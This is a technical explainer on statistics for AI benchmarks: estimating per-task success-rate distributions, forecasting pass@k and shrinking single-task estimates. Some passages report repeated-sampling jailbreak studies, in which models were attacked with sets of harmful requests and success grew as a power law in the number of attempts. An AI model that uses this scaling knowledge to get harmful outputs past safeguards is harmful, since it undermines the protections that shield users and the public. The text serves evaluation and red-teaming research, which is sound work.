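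### The 844 surgery patients

Efron's main binomial example comes from cancer surgery. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes near the tumour and test them for cancer. *Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter by Efron and Trevor Hastie, explains the analysis. Each of the 844 patients corresponds to a task, each removed node to an attempt, and each malignant node to a success. Surgeons removed between 1 and 69 nodes per patient, 19 on average. In 340 patients, or 40%, they found no malignant nodes.

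The chapter models the log density as a fourth-degree polynomial. The estimated distribution puts 12% of patients at a true malignancy rate of 1% or less, far below the 40% whose observed rate was zero. It puts 59% of patients at a rate of 20% or less and 7% at 80% or more. Most of the patients with an observed rate of zero therefore had a low but nonzero true rate and few nodes removed.

A spline with five coefficients, a grid from 0.01 to 0.99 and c₀ = 1 gives the same three percentages. The formulas give the weight at 0.01 a standard error of 0.9 percentage points and a bias of −0.5. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the standard deviation and bias were also about 0.9 and −0.5, so the formulas are accurate here. But the simulation drew the patients' rates from the fitted curve, so it assumed that the family of curves was right and couldn't test that assumption.

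The two fits agree on the 12%, but neither can show how many of those patients had a rate of exactly zero, because a patient with a rate of 1% and 19 removed nodes has an 83% chance of no malignant nodes.

### What each estimate is good for

Koenker compared Efron's smooth estimate with the spiky nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate on 1,000 measurements with normal noise of variance 1. In one test, the hidden values followed a smooth distribution, a narrow hump with a long flat tail on one side. Efron's estimate was closer to the truth, with an average earth mover's distance of 0.188 over 1,000 repetitions, compared with 0.343 for nonparametric maximum likelihood. In the other test, six sevenths of the hidden values were 0 and the rest were 2. Nonparametric maximum likelihood was closer in this test, with a distance of 0.096 compared with 0.401 for Efron's method, but Koenker reports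 results for only one data set.

Koenker also smoothed the spikes into a continuous curve. This reduced the average error in the smooth case to 0.190, almost as low as with Efron's method, but raised the error in the two-value case from 0.096 to 0.257. Koenker chose the amount of smoothing knowing the true distribution, and warns that the result "proves nothing at all".

A benchmark's tasks may form a lump at 0, a lump at 1 and a smooth spread between them, which is not much like either case. With a few attempts per task, a beta distribution is the most practical curve for summarising the mean and spread, but not for counting tasks near 0 and 1. Nonparametric maximum likelihood is better for checking whether any binomial mixture fits the counts. It can also represent lumps at 0 and 1, but it can't establish that they exist if other distributions without them also fit the counts exactly. A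 spline is worth using when the analyst has reason to expect a smooth distribution and there are enough attempts per task, perhaps ten or more, to determine its coefficients.

### Confidence intervals that allow for the unknown shape

Standard errors from a fitted curve can be badly misleading even with thousands of observations. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, simulated 10,000 measurements with normal noise and used Efron's spline with five coefficients to estimate the probability that a hidden value was positive, given its measurement. Their intervals, meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, worked well when the hidden values formed two separate humps. When most of the hidden values were close to zero, some of the intervals almost never contained the truth, because they accounted for variance but not for the bias caused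 by the limited family of curves.

They then tried between 2 and 15 coefficients. Coverage generally improved with more coefficients, but the intervals widened, eventually exceeding the width of those from a method that accounts for bias directly. An analyst with real data also can't know how many coefficients are enough.

Their own method estimates a quantity without first estimating the whole distribution. For binomial counts, it would work roughly as follows. Suppose the analyst wants the average of some function h(p) over G, such as the share of tasks with p of at least 0.5, for which h is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The analyst gives each count x a score q_x and averages the scores over tasks. For any G, the expected error of this average is

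$$\int_0^1 \left[\sum_{x=0}^{n} q_x\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x} - h(p)\right] dG(p).$$

The sum in the bracket is a polynomial in p. If h is p², the analyst can remove the bias by choosing scores that make the bracket zero for every p. No polynomial can match a step from 0 to 1, so if h is such a step, the error somewhere near it is at least a half. The analyst uses convex optimisation to find scores that balance the largest possible bias against the variance, then makes the interval wide enough to account for both.

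The largest possible bias depends on which distributions the analyst allows. Ignatiadis and Wager allowed distributions with a minimum amount of smoothness and excluded those that clearly conflicted with the data. They recommend repeating the analysis with different smoothness requirements, because choosing one takes knowledge of the subject. For success rates, a requirement that rules out groups of impossible tasks would prevent the analysis from finding them, and an evaluator may want to know whether they exist.

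Some limits can be calculated by hand. Suppose a share q of the task population has true rates of 5% or less. Each such task has at least a 0.95⁴ = 81% chance of no successes in four attempts, so at least 0.81q of all tasks should have none. In the invented data set, 60 of 200 tasks had no successes, and the 95% upper limit for the share of such tasks in the population is 35.8%, so q is at most 0.358/0.8145, or 44%. *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (2023) builds intervals by similar reasoning. It tests each hypothesis about the cumulative distribution against the least favourable distribution that satisfies it, and keeps the hypotheses that aren't rejected. These intervals don't rely on a large number of tasks.

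A more general approach accounts for sampling error in the linear program by allowing every distribution whose predicted shares fall within a margin of error of the observed shares, rather than requiring an exact match. The largest and smallest values of a quantity among these distributions form its confidence interval. If the margins hold for all counts at once with 95% probability, the same set of distributions gives valid intervals for any number of quantities.

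Ye adapts this approach to evaluations of language models when the target is the benchmark's own tasks. The width of the margins varies with the candidate distribution. If every task were either impossible or certain to be solved, repeating the evaluation would give the same counts, so the margins for that candidate can be very narrow. The resulting intervals have at least the stated coverage for any number of tasks and attempts, even for quantities that the analyst chooses after seeing the data. Ye found that intervals from a common shortcut, which treats observed rates as true rates and bootstraps them, covered the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

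This guarantee makes the intervals wide. Ye tests the method on several quantities, including a smoothed share of solvable tasks, which counts a task fully if its true success rate is at or above a small threshold and partly if it is below. With 1,000 simulated tasks, the median interval was 15 percentage points wide at 32 attempts per task and 6 points wide at 128. For the population the tasks were drawn from, a later version of Ignatiadis and Wager's method gave intervals about half as wide as Ye's, but its guarantee holds only for large samples and one quantity at a time.

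For some quantities, such as the share of tasks the model can solve at all, only one end of the interval is informative. The model solved 140 of the 200 invented tasks at least once, so this share is at least 70%. No number of failures can prove that the other 60 are impossible for the model, so the upper limit stays at 100%.

One-sided limits can still be useful when there are too few observations to reveal the full distribution. Kline and Walters studied employers who had received only a few applications each, and searched for the smallest share of discriminating jobs consistent with the estimated moments of the callback probabilities. In one experiment, each job received four applications, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively black names. They concluded that at least 85% of the jobs that contacted both white-named applicants and neither black-named applicant were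 discriminating.

### A recipe for reporting

An analyst with a few attempts per task can proceed as follows:

1. Run nonparametric maximum likelihood and compare the fitted shares with the observed ones. If the gap is too large to be luck, examine the noise model before interpreting any estimate of G.
2. Fit at least two families that treat the ends differently, such as a beta distribution and a beta with extra masses at 0 and 1. With enough attempts, add a spline and vary its penalty and number of coefficients.
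3. Calculate every quantity of interest from each fit, and use linear programming to find its range over all distributions that match the counts.
4. Give a single estimate only for quantities on which the fits agree and the range is narrow, along with a confidence interval. For the others, report the range, widened for sampling error.

The third step is necessary because different families can agree by coincidence. Under both the beta and the four-spike solution, 52% of the invented tasks have a true rate of at least 0.5, but under other exact fits that share ranges from 42% to 65%. For this data set, the analyst can report a standard deviation of about 0.39, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.41. The share of impossible tasks could be from zero to 24% even before allowing for sampling error, so a single figure would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of method.

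## Predicting success over many attempts

An evaluator who has run each task four times may want to know how many tasks the model would solve in a hundred tries. Some users can retry cheaply, and an attacker who wants a model to answer a harmful request needs only one success. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. At a task with true success rate p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

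$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, dG(p).$$

When k is at most n, the observed attempts are enough to estimate pass@k. The moment formula, applied to failures instead of successes, estimates the average of (1−p)^k, and pass@k is one minus that average. In the invented data set, this gives a pass@k of 0.525, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.70 for one to four attempts. For larger k, pass@k depends on moments of G that four attempts per task don't identify.

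For large k, pass@k depends mainly on the part of G near zero. A task with a true success rate of 5% fails all of 100 attempts only 0.6% of the time, so it hardly lowers pass@100. The chance of 100 failures is 37% for a task with a rate of 1%, and 90% for a rate of 0.1%. Pass@100 therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks have rates of about 1% or less. But four attempts barely distinguish these tasks from one another, because a task with a rate of 1% fails all four 96% of the time and a task with a rate of 0.1% does so 99.6% of the time.

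### Different forecasts from the same counts

The table compares four forecasts for the invented data. The beta distribution is the maximum likelihood fit, and the four-spike distribution reproduces the counts exactly, with 21.2% of tasks at p = 0. The outer columns give the lowest and highest pass@k among all distributions that match the observed shares exactly.

| Attempts | Lowest possible | Four spikes | Fitted beta | Highest possible |
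|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Extrapolating from four attempts to ten is fairly safe, since every distribution that fits the counts exactly gives a value between 0.76 and 0.81. At a hundred attempts, these values range from 0.76 to almost 1. The counts give no reason to prefer the beta forecast of 0.90 over other values in that range.

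The lower limit on pass@k follows from the upper limit on the share of impossible tasks, which linear programming put at 23.8%. A polynomial can prove that limit. The analyst looks for one in p, of degree four at most, that equals 1 at p = 0 and is never negative between 0 and 1. Its average over G can't be smaller than the share of impossible tasks, because each impossible task contributes 1 and no other task contributes less than 0. Four attempts per task identify that average, so every such polynomial gives a valid limit. The lowest limit comes from

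$$q(p) = \left(1-\frac{p}{0.325}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{p}{0.923}\right)^2.$$

Averaging q over G is equivalent to scoring each task by its number of successes and averaging the scores. A task scores 1 for no successes, −1.08 for one, 0.84 for two, −0.19 for three and 0.03 for four. The average over the 200 tasks is 0.238. No polynomial can give a tighter bound, because one distribution that matches the counts has 23.8% of its tasks at p = 0 and the rest at 0.325 and 0.923, where q is zero.

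Each task with one success in four attempts lowers the limit by about half a percentage point. The average score has a standard error of 4.8 points, so allowing for sampling error raises the limit to roughly 32%.

The distribution with 23.8% of tasks at zero also gives the lowest possible pass@k for every k above four. Singh and Singh show that, when the number of attempts per task is even, the same two distributions, one with a spike at 0 and the other with a spike at 1, are the extremes for every k larger than that number. The reasoning is similar to that for impossible tasks. A polynomial of degree four that meets (1−p)^k at 0 and touches it at 0.325 and 0.923 lies on or above the curve everywhere else, so its average is an upper limit on the failure rate.

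### Why the average follows a power law

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The average of this probability over a benchmark often falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why. It uses recorded attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 competition problems from MATH, and recorded attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with 159 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model complied. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On each problem or request, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially with k. When pass@k was first averaged over problems or requests, its negative log followed a power law, a·k^(−b), for most models.

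Their explanation is that a few tasks with tiny success rates dominate the average once the model has solved the others. They prove that if the density of G is close to C·p^(b−1) near p = 0, then for large k

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. The converse also holds under mild regularity conditions, so a power law in k implies a power-law density near zero.

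Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. When few failures remain, −log(pass@k) is nearly the same as 1 − pass@k. Substituting z = pk into the failure integral gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{b-1}dp = \frac{C}{k^b}\int_0^k \left(1-\frac{z}{k}\right)^k z^{b-1}dz,$$

and (1−z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), so the last integral approaches Γ(b). Roughly speaking, the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are those with rates below about 1/k, and their share of the total shrinks as k^(−b).

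For a beta distribution, b is the parameter α. The fit to the invented data has α = 0.343 and predicts that about 0.48·k^(−0.343) of the tasks remain unsolved after k attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That factor is 7.5 here, but about 1,000 for the fit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the LeetCode study, where α was 0.10. If some tasks are impossible, the unsolved share eventually levels off instead of following the power law. By contrast, every harmful request to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and failures fell faster than any power law.

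Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed a new way to forecast the exponent. The standard method plots −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line. Their *distributional estimator* instead fits a curve to the success rates of individual tasks and takes the exponent from the curve's shape near zero. It can't determine where a rate lies between 0 and 1/n, but it uses the share of tasks that appear to fall in that range. On simulated data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the standard method's, which they equate to saving two to four orders of magnitude in computation. The exponent wasn't known for the real data, so they could show only that the two methods agreed when each used all the attempts.

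The simulation measured how well the estimator finds an exponent when a power law holds, but the exponent can't be determined from the counts alone. In a construction by Singh and Singh, a density of 2p and a slightly perturbed version of it produce identical counts but have exponents of 2 and 1. With four attempts per task, the perturbation can leave 17 times as many failures after 1,000 attempts.

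### The binning flaw and its repair

Kazdan and colleagues, a group that includes Schaeffer, found that the distributional estimator, a binned fit, puts too much weight near zero, which makes its forecasts of pass@k too low for large k. They attribute the excess weight to the bins, which are wider at low rates. The method also treats an observed rate as if it were the true one. For example, a task with a true success rate of 2% has a 13% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, which would put it in a bin for rates below 1%.

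They also criticise the straight-line method. Its points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the size of the errors varies with k. A line fitted at small k may also follow a part of the curve that becomes unimportant at larger k. Some extrapolated lines predicted success rates above 100%.

Their replacement computes pass@k from a beta-binomial fit to the counts. They combine it with *dynamic sampling*, which assigns each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Hard problems provide most of the information about pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts at a problem with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1−p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for k = 1,000. Choosing later attempts based on earlier results would bias the moment formula, but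 the beta-binomial likelihood remains valid because each choice depends only on results it already includes.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts per problem, for between 100 and 200 problems from each of CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They fitted each method to a small sample of the attempts, predicted pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000, and compared the predictions with the full record. Their method came closest across models and data sets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. They give exact errors for a simulation with 64 problems, evenly spread true rates and 256 attempts in total, or four per problem on average. The mean squared errors for pass@1,000 were:

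| Fitting method | Equal attempts | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta | 0.030 | 0.0026 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |

With four attempts at each problem, the typical error was 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 points for the beta-binomial. But the simulation favors the beta-binomial method. The simulated success rates are evenly spread, which is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, so the method's tail has exactly the right form.

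### What a successful forecast depends on

Another simulation by Kazdan and colleagues violates the assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution. Half of the problems have a true rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so pass@k can never exceed 0.5. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the forecasts were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as this population would predict a pass@1,000 of 0.98. With 200 problems and four attempts at each, a chi-squared test would miss the poor fit more than half the time. Dynamic sampling lowered the forecasts quickly because it gave most of the attempts to the impossible problems. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast may not approach the true pass@k even with unlimited attempts, because a benchmark's success rates may not follow a beta distribution.

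The beta tail has been a reasonable but imperfect guess on real benchmarks. From the 10,000-attempt records for Llama 3 models, Singh and Singh calculated the counts that 64 attempts per problem would produce on average, then fitted a beta-binomial to them. For the 8B and 70B models on MATH, the fit predicted that 8.7% and 4.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with 6.6% and 3.0% in the records after smoothing. On CodeContests it predicted 72.3%, compared with 68.1%. On GSM8K, the understatement by a factor of more than 85 amounted to only 0.2 percentage points of pass@1,000, because the model solved nearly every problem. Such an error is negligible for a benchmark score but serious for an evaluator who needs to know how often a safeguard will hold.

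Without the beta assumption, the exact counts from 16 attempts on MATH would allow anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems to remain unsolved by the 70B model after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts, the range shrinks to between 3.1% and 3.2%, but this requires knowing, without sampling error, the share of problems with each of the 65 possible success counts. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was not precise enough to compute these bounds, and a sample of 128 problems gives the larger shares only to within a few percentage points.

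Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested such forecasts more strictly by recording them before collecting the data to check them. The study compared a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five versions given further training. Yang ran each model 256 times on 3,000 problems and used nonparametric maximum likelihood to estimate how success rates differed between the original and each trained version. Yang then drew 4,096 fresh attempts per model on the 700 hardest problems.

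All 45 observed differences in pass@k fell inside their 90% forecast intervals. The forecasts reused the same problems at nested values of k, so this is much weaker evidence than 45 independent forecasts would give. At 4,096 attempts the intervals were also about six percentage points wide, while the actual differences were below one point. One version, trained on worked solutions, was forecast to trail the original by 0.3 points but led it by 0.8. Yang's explanation is that 256 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, because both usually produce no successes. In 4,096 attempts, a task with the higher rate has a 98% chance of at least one success, while a task with the lower rate has a 4% chance. Yang advises sampling directly at the values of k that a claim is about.

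### Flattening curves and faulty tasks

These tests used small or older models, but the same difficulty arises with a more capable one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) ran GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 hard mathematics problems. Its pass@k was 29% for one attempt and rose to 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46% with successive doublings up to 32 attempts. A beta distribution that matches the first two figures predicts about 52% for 32 attempts and 67% for 1,000. The observed gains shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling, and Epoch AI estimated from this that the curve would level off below 50%.

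As a check, the researcher gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. This makes it less likely that many of the unsolved problems are nearly solvable, but ten is a small sample. If another 100 attempts would solve 30 problems (a tenth of the benchmark) out of the 125 that no model had solved, a random sample of ten would still include none of those 30 about one time in twenty. In the article's example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving a problem, so 132 failures don't rule out that a model can solve it.

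Some tasks that appear impossible are faulty. In 2025, Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of FrontierMath problems, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Not every error makes a problem unsolvable, but wrong answer keys may explain part of GPT-5's levelling off. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, in an audit of software tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tasks add to the group with success rates at or near zero, so repairing them changes G. A forecast of pass@k therefore applies only to the version of the benchmark that produced the counts.

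Predictions also apply only to the same test conditions. Yang found that a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer cut off 30.6% of one model's answers, which counted as failures. The share fell to 5.6% at 32,000 tokens. The formulas don't cover an agent that learns from earlier failures, because its success rate changes between attempts.

### Measuring instead of extrapolating

For moderate k, it is often practical to measure success over k attempts directly. *Blind Spots* (2026) ran several models 32 times on each task in two sets of command-line tasks, using a fresh environment for every attempt. On one set, the success rate of the large model GLM-5.2 rose from 72.8% with one attempt to 92.0% with 32, while that of the much smaller Tmax-9B rose from 55.1% to 84.0%. The gap between them narrowed from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0, which single-attempt scores could not have shown.

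An evaluator can make such measurements with far fewer attempts by dropping each task once the model solves it. Meir and colleagues propose giving every unsolved task one attempt per round. The share of tasks still unsolved after k rounds is a direct estimate of 1 − pass@k. Stopping at the first success would bias the average observed success rate, but it doesn't affect whether a task was solved within k attempts. Meir and colleagues also use these results to estimate the power-law exponent when running every task many times is impractical.

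In the invented data set, 140 tasks already have a success, so only the other 60 need more attempts to measure pass@100, up to 96 each. That takes at most 5,760 attempts, compared with 19,200 for all 200 tasks. The model should solve about 40 of the 60 if the fitted beta is right, or about 18 if the four-spike distribution is right.

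## Reading results for single tasks and for differences between models

In the invented data set, 60 tasks have an observed success rate of 0%, but the model would probably solve a few of them on another attempt. An analyst can improve the estimate for any one task by combining that task's results with information from the other 199 tasks about G, the distribution of true success rates.

### The estimate for one task

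Suppose true success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of x successes in n attempts is proportional to p^x(1−p)^(n−x). Multiplying this by the beta density gives another beta distribution, with parameters α+x and β+n−x. Its mean is the empirical Bayes estimate of the task's true rate:

$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\alpha+\beta+n} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

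The right-hand side is a weighted average of the task's observed rate and the overall mean. The prior has the same effect as α+β extra attempts, α of them successful. In the invented data, the fitted parameters add up to 0.656, so the prior is equivalent to about two thirds of an attempt, and the observed rate has a weight of 4/4.656 = 0.86. This weight is also the *reliability* of the observed rates, the share of their variance that comes from true differences between tasks (0.151/0.176).

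The table compares the beta estimates with those from the four-spike distribution that reproduces the counts exactly. The last column gives the lowest and highest estimates among all distributions that do so.

| Successes out of 4 | Observed rate | Fitted beta | Four spikes | Range over all exact fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.067–0.079 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.21–0.33 |
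| 2 | 0.50 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.41–0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.718 | 0.761 | 0.70–0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.917–0.928 |

For a task with no successes, the estimate hardly depends on the shape chosen for G. It is the chance that a fifth attempt succeeds after four failures, and the only unknown in it is the fifth moment of G. The counts allow that moment to vary by just 0.0037, which moves the estimate by 0.012. The same change moves the estimate for a task with two successes by 0.22, because far fewer tasks have two successes and the two can occur in six different orders. (The beta's 0.933 lies just outside the range in the last row because the beta doesn't reproduce the counts exactly.)

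The analyst can test such estimates without a fifth attempt by setting aside each of the four attempts in turn and predicting its result from the other three. The other three all failed in 264 cases, and the attempt set aside succeeded in 24 of these (9.1%). The fitted beta distribution predicts 0.343/3.656 = 9.4%.

Even with a good estimate of the mean, an individual task's true rate remains very uncertain. Under the fitted beta, half of the tasks with no successes have true rates below 2.5%, but one in twenty has a rate above 31%. Under the four-spike distribution, most of the tasks with no successes are impossible. So the analyst can expect about four successes if the model tries all 60 tasks once more, but can't tell how many of the 60 are impossible.

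The mean squared error across tasks is 0.0246 for the observed rates and 0.0211 for the beta estimates. This 14% reduction equals one minus the reliability. It is small because these tasks differ so much that each estimate should give most of the weight to the task's own results. If success rates followed a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5, the observed rate would get a weight of only 0.29 and the error would fall by 71%. Some tasks get worse estimates. For example, an impossible task always has an observed rate of 0, which is correct, but a beta estimate of 0.074.

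### Why a histogram of the estimates is too narrow

It is tempting to plot the 200 improved estimates and read the plot as the distribution of true rates. But the improved estimates vary less than the true rates do, just as the observed rates vary more:

| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0.176 | 0.42 |
| True rates (estimated) | 0.151 | 0.39 |
| Empirical Bayes estimates | 0.130 | 0.36 |

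No empirical Bayes estimate is below 0.074, so a plot of the estimates would show no tasks under 5%, although the fitted beta distribution puts 19% of true rates there. The estimates vary less than the true rates because, by the law of total variance, the variance of the true rates equals the variance of the estimates plus the average variance of a task's true rate given its count, which is 0.021 here.

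Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*, trace warnings about this mistake to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who complained in 1940 that colleagues treated corrected measurements of stars as an improved picture of the population. Eddington thought this picture was as far from the truth in one direction as the raw measurements were in the other. This is true of the invented data if distance is measured as a ratio, since 0.176/0.151 and 0.151/0.130 are both about 1.16.

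Jaffe and colleagues use a marketing experiment with 543 groups of customers as an example. The empirical Bayes estimates suggest that a promotional email made almost every group more likely to visit a website, but the estimated distribution of true effects shows that a sizable fraction of the groups became less likely to visit.

An old remedy is to stretch the estimates away from their mean until they have the right variance. In the invented data, this changes the estimate for a task with no successes from 0.074 to about 0.04, and for a task with four successes from 0.933 to about 0.965. But the posterior mean has the smallest average squared error, so stretching the estimates increases that error, here by about 4%. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the increase never exceeds 100% when the analyst knows G. In their simulation of 2,500 points in two clusters, stretching raised the average squared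 error from 0.47 to 0.60, but it reduced the squared distance between the distribution of the estimates and the true distribution from 0.126 to 0.044.

Ranking the tasks is a third purpose. In *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, Shen and Louis (1998) point out that no set of estimates can be best for individual values, the histogram and the ranks at once, and propose a compromise. In *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) argue that reporting a single set of estimates that does well on all three makes results easier to communicate and more credible.

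The case for a compromise is weaker for benchmarks with a few attempts per task. Four attempts can produce only five different success counts, so any rule that turns counts into estimates gives a histogram with at most five bars. The analyst would do better to report posterior means for single tasks and the fitted distribution for the population, and to label which is which. Ranking tasks needs care only when they have different numbers of attempts. A task solved in its only attempt has a higher observed rate than one solved in nine of ten attempts, but a lower estimate under the fitted beta (0.81 compared with 0.88).

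### What different priors assume

Fitting one beta distribution to all tasks assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher success rate on one task than on another. If the benchmark's builders have labelled the tasks by topic or difficulty, the analyst can use a prior that depends on those labels.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, did this for subgroups of questions, such as the topics within a benchmark. They tested small models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b. They first used a regression to predict a model's accuracy on each subgroup from features such as the text of the questions and the model's confidence. They then averaged this prediction with the subgroup's observed accuracy, giving the observed accuracy more weight when the subgroup was large or the regression fitted poorly.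 The prior is a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with the same variance for every subgroup.

Fogliato and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each data set and used the full data set as the truth. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error of their method's estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the subgroup's own accuracy and 20% lower than that of the regression. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large, the method did worse than plain averages, with an error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0010. They also warn that their 95% intervals are only meant to cover the truth 95% of the time on average across subgroups, so the interval for one subgroup of interest may cover the truth less often.

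Their formula needs a change for single tasks because it estimates the noise in each accuracy from that accuracy itself. A task with zero or four successes therefore appears to have no noise and keeps its observed rate. In the invented data, this would leave 128 of the 200 estimates uncorrected. A beta prior with binomial noise avoids the problem.

Another option is to fix the prior in advance. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use a uniform prior for every question, which amounts to adding one success and one failure to its results. They aim to rank models and quantify the uncertainty in the models' overall scores. With equal numbers of attempts, this prior gives the same ranking as plain averages, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every average.

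For single tasks, a uniform prior can make matters worse. It assumes that every true success rate between 0 and 1 is equally common, whereas the invented tasks are mostly near the ends:

| Method | Estimate for 0 of 4 | Estimate for 4 of 4 | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 1 | 0.157 |
| Uniform prior | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Fitted beta prior | 0.074 | 0.933 | 0.145 |

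The uniform prior also does poorly at predicting one attempt from the other three. After three failures, it implies a 20% chance that the next attempt succeeds, more than twice the observed rate of 9.1%.

Hariri and colleagues also consider taking the prior for each question from an earlier version of the same model. They simulated eight models answering 30 questions, changed the models' success rates somewhat, and counted each old attempt as one new attempt. The old results improved the ranking when there were few new ones, but with 16 old attempts per question, the ranking eventually became worse than with a uniform prior. Counting old attempts at full weight is justified only if an update leaves the success rate on every question unchanged. When the rates do change, the error matters more as new attempts accumulate, because those attempts could give a better ranking on their own.

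### The correlation between two models

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B four times each on the same 200 tasks and wants to know whether they find the same tasks hard. Write p_A and p_B for their true rates on a task and r_A and r_B for their observed rates. Each observed rate is the true rate plus luck. If the two models' attempts are independent, A's luck on a task has nothing to do with B's luck or with either true rate, so

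$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B) = \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The covariance therefore needs no correction, but each model's variance does, because it includes that model's sampling noise. The analyst subtracts the noise variance from each model's variance, as for a single model, and divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two corrected variances. This is equivalent to dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

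If both models have the same spread as the invented data and the raw correlation is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.80/0.86 = 0.93. Two models with identical true rates on every task would have a raw correlation of about 0.86, so 0.80 is close to the highest value normally possible with four attempts per task for each model. One attempt per task for each model is enough to estimate the covariance but not the corrected correlation, which also requires an estimate of each model's true spread.

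The correction can give impossible values when a reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, applied it to two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. Both measures varied between training runs, and each was averaged over two runs. When the correlation was computed within each of the 100 classes of a standard image collection, the corrected value exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite under broad conditions, even if separate runs supply the correlation and the reliabilities, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero and dividing by it then gives an arbitrarily large result.

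They correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. This deliberately undercorrects. With 500 simulated units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Success rates on a varied benchmark are usually reliable enough for the ordinary correction, but those on a set of tasks of similar difficulty may not be.

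The correction also requires the two models' errors to be independent. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two measures when both came from the same training run. In a benchmark, a server failure that spoils the same task for both models would also correlate their errors, which would raise the covariance and make the models look more alike than they are.

### Noise in the difference between two models

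A corrected correlation of 0.93 still leaves room for real differences on particular tasks. The variance of the true difference across tasks is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B) = \mathrm{Var}(p_A) + \mathrm{Var}(p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

In the example, the true differences have a variance of 0.151 + 0.151 − 0.281 = 0.021, which is a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The observed differences have a variance of 0.070 and a standard deviation of 27 points. Noise therefore makes up 70% of their variance, compared with only 14% for each model's own rates. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes most of the true variation, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, but the noise from both models adds up. Even with 16 attempts per model, noise would make up 37% of the variance of the observed differences.

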